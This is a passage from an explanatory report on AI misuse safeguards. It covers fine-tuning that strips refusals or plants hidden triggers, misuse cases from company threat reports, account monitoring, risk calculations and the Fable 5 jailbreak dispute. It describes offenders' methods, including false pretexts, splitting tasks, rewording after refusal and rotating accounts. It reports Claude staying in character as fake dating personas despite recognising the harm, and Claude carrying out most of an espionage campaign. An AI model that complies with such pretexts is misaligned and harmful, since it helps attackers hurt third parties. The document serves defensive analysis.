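All 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests, kept between 97 and 113 per cent of the separation at the last word or word fragment of the request. The researchers also measured it slightly later, after the formatting marks that follow the request and just before the answer begins. A median of 38 per cent remained at that point in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87 per cent in the others. Models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more kept less of the separation there.

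So the models had not lost the distinction. A probe can detect information in a model but can't show whether the model uses it. Guo and colleagues have more direct evidence. They copied last-layer activations from a safety-trained model into its fine-tuned version while both processed the same harmful request. The original model scored refusal words higher than compliant ones at the start of an answer, and the copying restored 96.9 per cent of that gap. They argue that refusal depends on a narrow pathway near the model's output, which small changes to the weights can disrupt.

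Earlier research is consistent with this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes it as showing that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and involves only a small share of the model's weights. A model that begins with a helpful phrase instead of an apology may then continue with the answer.

Wang and colleagues argue that models lose their safeguards through the same process whether the loss is accidental or deliberate. In both cases, the model learns a general shift from refusing requests to answering them, which carries over to harmful requests that were not in the training data. This would explain why screening the data for harmful content is not enough. Harmless examples can also contribute to the shift, although most ordinary ones seem to contribute little.

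### Precautions for honest customers

LoRA reduces the early damage to safeguards, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B show, but the protection wears off as training continues. Qwen2.5-7B held up better, with 9.1 per cent of its answers unsafe after LoRA training on 5,000 examples.

Customers can also add examples of refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 of them into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of harmful answers was about 20 to 22 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent without them. That was still far above the 5.5 per cent before retraining.

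Repairing the model afterwards worked much better in the newer experiments. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones. General ability mostly stayed stable, although one model lost more than 10 points on a reading test. The tests of general ability don't count refusals of harmless requests, so they wouldn't show whether the repaired models had become overcautious.

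The most useful precaution is to test every fine-tuned model with plain harmful requests before release. Chance has such a large effect that a good result for one version doesn't show that the next is safe, even if both were trained on identical data. The test can be small. If a model complies with 20 per cent of such requests, a test of 20 requests has about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

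### Removing refusals on purpose

A simple test is less reliable against someone who wants the safeguard to fail. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's data may look innocuous and that the resulting model may behave well until it receives a trigger only the attacker knows. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that gave the worst kind of answer to 63.3 per cent of harmful requests that included the trigger, but to only 4.2 per cent of those without it, a rate that might have passed an inspection.

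Deliberately removing safeguards was also cheap. In 2023, Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents.

In February 2025, FAR.AI found that the problem persisted in the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight model from DeepSeek. All four refused almost every harmful request before fine-tuning and rarely refused afterwards. Each fine-tuned model scored above 80 per cent for harmfulness on a test that rates how specific and convincing the answers are, as well as whether the model refuses. Two of the companies screened the training data, but the researchers got past the screening.

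Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on answers would have stopped their attacks on the three commercial models. Fine-tuning does not change such a filter, because it is separate from the model. They did not expect it to stop more sophisticated attacks. They recommended that developers assess the danger of any fine-tunable model as if it would never refuse a request.

The companies have since changed what they offer:

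- OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Existing customers will lose the ability to start new training on 6 January 2027, but can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying ones.
- Google has had no model that customers can fine-tune through its Gemini API since May 2025, as Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* explains. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows that its cloud platform still offers the service.
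- Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026 (Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the date). Customers had fine-tuned that model through Amazon's cloud, however. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called it the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude.

These changes reduce the opportunities for attack, but OpenAI gives no safety reason for its decision, and retiring an old model is routine.

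Checks on fine-tuned models are more clearly a safety measure. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers fail. There is no separate category for weapons. Microsoft screens customers' training data on its Azure cloud platform and tests the finished model before customers can deploy it. These checks should catch most large accidental losses of safeguards, but a model with a hidden trigger for harmful behavior could still pass.

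### What downloadable weights take away

When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's service, the developer can still filter the model's answers, review or ban the account, and switch the model off. These safeguards all depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model, so they no longer work when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer.

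| Safeguard | Fine-tuned on the developer's service | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fine-tuning can weaken it | Fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can keep them running | They work only if the user runs them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Available | None by the developer |
| Withdrawal of an unsafe model | Possible | Impossible for existing copies |
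| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Remain until someone fills them | Remain until someone fills them |

The loss need not be serious for an honest user. The school could download a model, add a publicly available filter and keep its own records, which would give it much of the protection that a commercial service provides. It may also have good reasons to use open weights, such as keeping pupils' data on its own computers. But someone has to set up and maintain these safeguards, including any help for distressed users, and an attacker will leave them out.

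Releasing a model's weights is permanent because people who have downloaded them can keep and share copies even after the developer takes the originals down. If researchers discover that a hosted commercial model is dangerous, its developer can add a filter the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one. Developers deciding whether to release weights therefore have to allow for attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

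### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training makes a model less likely to express dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge, so a little fine-tuning can undo much of the training's effect. The main alternative for open-weight models is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal if an attacker removes its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) concludes that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

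Restoring knowledge that a model lacks should be harder than turning off its refusals. Turning off refusals can take as few as 10 examples because the model already has the knowledge. To restore missing knowledge, an attacker has to find accurate material on the subject, prepare it and train the model on it. This is a real obstacle for a novice, who may not know which material to look for, but a much smaller one for an expert who already has the material.

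An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Filtering the training data limits what a model can recall, but a user can still supply a scientific paper in the prompt, or connect the model to a search engine, and ask for an explanation. A model with strong general reasoning may also work out some of the missing information. Qi and colleagues expected that data selection could reduce the scope and severity of harmful answers but not prevent them completely.

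The filter will also make mistakes. Suppose that 100,000 out of a billion documents are dangerous, and a filter catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the rest. The training data will still contain 1,000 dangerous documents and will lose nearly 10 million harmless ones. If most of the harmless documents removed are about biology, the model will be less useful to biologists. A developer can change a classifier's settings for vetted researchers, but to give them the filtered knowledge it would have to train or maintain a second model.

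Filtering training data, like strictly filtering requests, is better suited to preventing misuse for biological and chemical weapons than for hacking, because hacking draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful. It would hardly affect fraud or harassment, which require little more than fluent writing. It also wouldn't help a distressed person whose chatbot agrees too readily, because that failure doesn't come from dangerous knowledge.

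Researchers have also looked for ways to make the weights harder to retrain. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues mentioned models that would stop working properly if someone tried to fine-tune them, but said nobody had yet achieved safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. Any such method would have to withstand unlimited attempts, because an attacker with the weights can work in private without risking a ban. It would also have to block harmful retraining while still allowing harmless uses, such as retraining for the school's algebra lessons.

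## How do people who misuse AI behave in practice?

Red-teaming measures what an attacker could do, while most of the evidence about actual misuse comes from threat reports, in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe accounts they have banned. Many of the banned users did little to disguise what they wanted from the model, and put more effort into hiding their identity and location.

### Who gets into the reports

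A company's threat reports include only the people it caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents the company's most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. This sample was also selective, because they chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail.

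Company reports cover only the offenders the company catches, which can greatly distort the picture of how people misuse AI. In an invented example, 600 offenders ask openly for harmful help and 400 split their project into harmless-looking requests. If the company catches half of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, its reports will cover 300 people who asked openly and 20 who split their requests. Those who asked openly will make up 94 per cent of the recorded cases but only 60 per cent of offenders.

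The companies are also reporting on their own performance, and outsiders can't read most of the conversations. Anthropic's account is more credible where it admits failures. In one case linked to Chinese police and security bodies, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

### How offenders ask

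The reports don't show how common each method was among offenders, though the cases Anthropic has published include all four main methods. Guru and colleagues classified accounts by what their users wanted, not by how they phrased their requests. In 69 per cent of the accounts, users sought help developing attack tools, mostly malware, while in only 6.5 per cent did they use Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network.

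| Method | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | A Kenyan operator ordered batches of 50 political posts that had to look spontaneous | Claude wrote them |
| False pretext | Chinese state-sponsored hackers posed as a security firm | Claude carried out most of the operation |
| Split-up task | An Iranian malware developer divided projects into harmless-looking pieces | Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent with the pieces |
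| Technical jailbreak | An AI company tried over 12,000 prompts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning | Most failed, and the company reused those that worked in a larger campaign |

People who use AI for propaganda and fraud usually seem to make plain requests. Anthropic mentions refusals in only two of the nine influence operations it describes. One person in Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" that requested invented news from Claude in fixed batches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which some workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Writing posts and translating messages are everyday tasks, so a filter has little to detect unless the user reveals the purpose.

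Some offenders responded to a refusal by softening the request. When Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, the operator of a Malaysian election-manipulation platform negotiated more innocent wording and carried on. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. The operation continued, but Claude did not help with its most dangerous part.

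False pretexts are more useful when a request looks dangerous by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the hackers convinced Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work independently. Guru and colleagues report that the group got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. People set the strategy and directed the final theft of data.

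People can also build a pretext into a product. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that customers were paying to talk to machines they believed were human. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

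People who misuse AI often split up a task after a model refuses it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language users who asked ChatGPT for malware code step by step after it had blocked their direct requests. A weapons group in Yemen spread work on rocket guidance software over many sessions with Claude and hid what the software was for. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

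Technical jailbreaks are rare in these reports. In the clearest example, the search with 12,000 prompts, the company wanted Claude's reasoning to train its own model. Perhaps most offenders don't need jailbreaks, but people who have a good one may also be the hardest to catch.

### The influence campaigns of October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns in which much of the work took place outside ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't offer its service in Russia, so the Russian operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models.

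The campaign was built around a fake research centre in Latin America and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but a stricter filter would probably not have stopped a request to polish a progress report, because that is ordinary office work.

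The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts. OpenAI put the Russian operation in category 5 of a six-category scale of reach and impact, the first operation it had disrupted at that level.

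Another Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August, also used VPNs and made ordinary requests for posts. It promoted a supposed expert institute, and its typical posts got few views (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)). How operators distribute their material therefore seems to matter more than whether AI wrote it.

### The Grok images

The most widespread misuse of AI on record did not require users to circumvent safeguards. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav. Users could do this with simple instructions such as "put her in a bikini", according to a news report on LexisNexis.

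The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. It conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including images of men and children.

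The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group's AI-assisted analysis found 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, to be sexualised. About 0.5 per cent appeared to show children, or roughly 23,000 of the 4.6 million. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The group didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so some of the estimated 3 million sexualised images may have been harmless.

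X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January. It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. However, later that month, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app apparently still undressed real people.

The effect of the restrictions is unknown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample ended on 9 January, the day of the first restriction. A fair test would need a similar count from the following weeks, and it would have to include the separate app, since users could have moved there.

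The episode only partly supports the claim that simple barriers stop most casual misuse. It shows that people will ask for a harmful result on an enormous scale when it takes one plain sentence, but not how many of them would have given up after a refusal. My best estimate is that most would have, but the evidence is indirect.

In Gray Swan's public contests, only about a quarter of the listed participants got past a model's safeguards, although they had volunteered to try. People who want a crude picture of a classmate or a celebrity would probably try less hard.

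The counts also measure images rather than people, so a few heavy users may have made a large share of the images. A paywall may put off casual users, but anyone who pays can still make the images. Its main advantage is that payment details make an account easier to trace.

### How developers monitor accounts

One investigation by Anthropic involved nearly every stage of account monitoring. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier also blocked all the related exchanges, but Anthropic was worried by the project's link to a military institute and investigated further.

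The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, helped take down the networks that disguised their location, and informed other AI developers and government authorities. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

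Investigators consider more than the number of flags. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and gave it a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible harm. The hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100, even though several low-risk accounts used more than their 30 attack techniques. The hackers stood out because they had Claude chain the techniques together with little supervision.

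Repeated probing is much easier to notice than a single accident. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, and a person reviews any account with three flags in a month. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests in a month has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of being reviewed. If the filter flags half of an attacker's attempts, 20 attempts in a month will trigger a review more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Someone who gets a harmful answer by accident may have sent only one relevant request, which the filter may not have flagged.

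If the filter wrongly flags 5 per cent of a chemist's requests, the chemist has an 88 per cent chance of being reviewed over 100 requests. This is a good reason to have a person look at the account before banning it. Monitoring works better against someone who searches for a jailbreak by trial and error than against someone who copies one, because a copied jailbreak may work on the first attempt.

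An attacker can avoid the three-flag limit by spreading the 20 attempts over ten accounts. The Bangladeshi news operation rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Other offenders used stolen access keys, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign this way. The chikungunya platform also used a service that didn't retain its data, which left investigators with less to examine.

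Developers respond by looking for patterns that connect accounts, such as shared infrastructure or habits, and by exchanging information. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts and ban those that don't provide it. It says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but it doesn't report any resulting arrests or prosecutions.

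Bans often fail to keep determined groups away. OpenAI disrupted an Iranian-linked operation in August 2024 and had to ban it again the next year (OpenAI, *STORM-2035*, 2025). A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 also returned (OpenAI, *Operation “Stop News”*, 2025). When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

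Banning an account doesn't undo work the user has already finished. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

### Where refused users go

Some people who misuse AI move to a model with weaker safeguards. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills by collecting its answers as training material. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

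The developer of the chikungunya platform automated the same move by adding a system that sent biology prompts to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. Before releasing an update, the developer ran a test that failed if any of these prompts reached Claude.

Switching to another model can still reduce harm if that model is less capable. A researcher working on bird flu, including how the virus adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Classifiers on the stronger models block such work. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards, but the models' poor results on expert biology tasks make its judgement plausible.

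Some people carry on without the model that refused them. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report indicating that the campaign had gone ahead. The user's reports also mentioned locally run Chinese models. OpenAI found matching posts online, but few people had viewed them. The refusal may have made the campaign less effective, or the plan may have been poor from the start.

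People who misuse AI sometimes use several models because each does a different job, not because of displacement. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies.

Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Strong safeguards may have driven offenders elsewhere, but the pattern could also arise because Fable was released only in June, late in the period the report covers, or because Anthropic missed some misuse.

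These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often. Measuring that would require following refused users from one company to the next, and each company normally sees only its own accounts. People who give up are the hardest to count, because they do nothing further that a threat report could describe.

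## How much protection can safeguards realistically offer?

To estimate how much harm a bypass will cause, a developer needs to know more than that it takes an expert seven hours. The harm also depends on how many people would try, how soon they would give up, how much the model would help anyone who got through, and how quickly the developer would notice and repair the bypass. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) combines these factors into one calculation for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI, where some of the researchers work, describes the calculation as the link between red-teaming results and estimates of risk.

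### From effort to risk

The calculation concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice works on it for more than two weeks. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the average damage from a success (D), and how long different novices would keep trying. The expected damage per year is then

risk = a × D × average chance of success.

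The developer works out the risk in a world without the AI assistant and in a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the release adds. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the help a model gives beyond what other available tools provide.

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they spend getting past the safeguards. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would need t weeks to reach some point in a project, and that getting the same answers past the safeguards takes a further E weeks. Clymer and colleagues assume that

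chance of success after t + E weeks, protected = chance after t weeks, unprotected.

In the invented example below, 100 novices a year make an attempt, and safeguards double the time they need for the same progress.

| How long the novice keeps trying | Novices | Success, no assistant | Success, unprotected assistant | Success, protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60 | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
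| 4 months | 30 | 1.5% | 8% | 3% |
| 8 months | 10 | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Expected successes a year | 100 | 1.15 | 6.2 | 2.3 |

The safeguards prevent more than three-quarters of the successes that the unprotected assistant would add, but releasing the protected assistant still doubles the number of successes, from 1.15 to 2.3. The benefit also depends on novices giving up as soon as they would without the safeguards. If they all kept trying for twice as long, the safeguards would only delay the harm.

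Detection adds to the time a bypass takes. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, rather than banning them, and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers can't use. If finding a jailbreak took seven hours but led to five bans, and each account took four days to replace, the bypass would take about three weeks in total.

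The speed of repairs determines how much an attacker can get from a jailbreak. The imaginary developer retrains its model and classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, and its experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day. An attacker whose project needs 60 answers may therefore have to find as many as 20 jailbreaks, whereas one would be enough if repairs took a month.

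Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards stop working altogether. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices need months to finish a project. A developer that restricted access within one month would have acted in time. The researchers acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and leave such fast threats as an open problem.

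Rapid repair only helps if the developer learns of the flaw, and actual repair times vary widely. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI took one business day to fix two flaws that US government testers had found in ChatGPT Agent. However, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

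Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It works best for finding out which input matters most, and is much less reliable for exact risk figures.

The harm from accidental misuse is simpler to calculate. It is the number of relevant conversations or tasks, times the failure rate, times the average harm per failure. Nobody is searching for the remaining failures, so halving the failure rate roughly halves the harm. Halving the number of jailbreaks may reduce harm much less, because attackers can switch to the ones that are left.

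### Layers that fail together

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. If three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If all three miss the same attacks, 10 per cent get through, the same as with one layer.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the Swiss cheese model from accident research to analyze methods for training AI systems to behave as intended. In this model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes, and accidents happen when the holes line up. The same reasoning applies to filters.

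A small overlap in what the layers miss can remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose that 1 per cent of attacks use a disguise that none of the three layers can recognise, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still misses 10 per cent overall, about 1.07 per cent of attacks get past all three, more than ten times as many as with full independence. An attacker who finds the disguise can get past all three layers every time.

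Overlaps between layers are likely because developers build them in similar ways. A classifier and the model it protects may both be language models trained on much the same text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. The paper is about AI systems that write, defend and test software, so its evidence applies only indirectly to misuse filters.

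Layers that run separately don't necessarily fail independently. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that they had bypassed its restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that persuading the model to continue after a refusal doesn't disable the classifiers, which run separately and provide the strongest protection. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

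The reply is a good argument for having classifiers, but a disguise that gets an attack past the model may also be unusually likely to get it past the classifier. Testers can check this by running the classifier on attacks that have already got past the model. Suppose the model and the classifier each miss 10 per cent of all attacks, but the classifier misses 60 per cent of those the model misses. Then 6 per cent of all attacks get past both, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were independent.

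A mediocre safeguard whose weaknesses differ from those of the existing layers can add more protection than a good one that shares them. A layer that misses half of all attacks, independently of the others, halves the number that get through, whereas a layer that misses only 5 per cent adds nothing if those are exactly the attacks the others miss. Identity checks and account reviews are promising because they use evidence that a cleverly worded prompt doesn't change.

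### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had suspended access for everyone by the end of 12 June. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that more than 1,000 hours of pre-release testing found no universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of security flaws, describes the research in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had sent it to her privately. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented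 the work as repair. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs in several manual steps.

The US government imposed export controls on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order gave no specific details of the security concern. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the controls. Senator Mark Warner accepts that such restrictions may sometimes be warranted, but he criticised the lack of clear rules and a transparent process.

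Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The open letter had also pointed out that other models could reproduce the findings.

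These results suggest that the bypass gave attackers very little, although Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. They also cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they don't show what the same technique might have found in harder code.

Anthropic then added its new classifier, which blocks nearly every use of the reported technique. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns.

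Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but right about the harm from false positives.

### Grading a jailbreak

Much of the dispute was about whether the bypass was serious. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak only gets answers to requests in the safety margin, meaning requests the filter blocks as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. By the end of June, Anthropic considered all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be minor.

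After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
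| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total score gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak has already revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow and unreliable. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

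Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today rates CJS-0, because attackers can now find the flaw with any security scanner.

By this rule, the Amazon technique would probably rate CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor guide to the overall danger. A jailbreak's score falls as other widely available models improve, even though attackers can then do more.

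The result also depends on who does the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own products and have reasons to understate them. They propose an independent body that would grade reports, alert every affected developer and publish repair times.

### What the help is worth

Capability gain is hard to measure because a model can answer exam questions well and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that mimic the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic,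 Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent. More of its members also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

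When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 of 1,000 attempts at such a task would succeed without AI, the central estimate means about 4 more would succeed with it. AI would add about 16 successes at the high end of the range and prevent about 3 at the low end. Safeguards can't prevent more harm than the model would otherwise add, so on these figures even perfect filters on mid-2025 models would have had a modest effect on novices.

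The trial was too small for firm conclusions. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial also can't show how much later models help. The participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only near the end. Those models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, which newer ones may get right. People are also becoming better at using AI, and developers can connect models to specialised tools or laboratory robots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, the trial was easier than reality in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate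 tasks.

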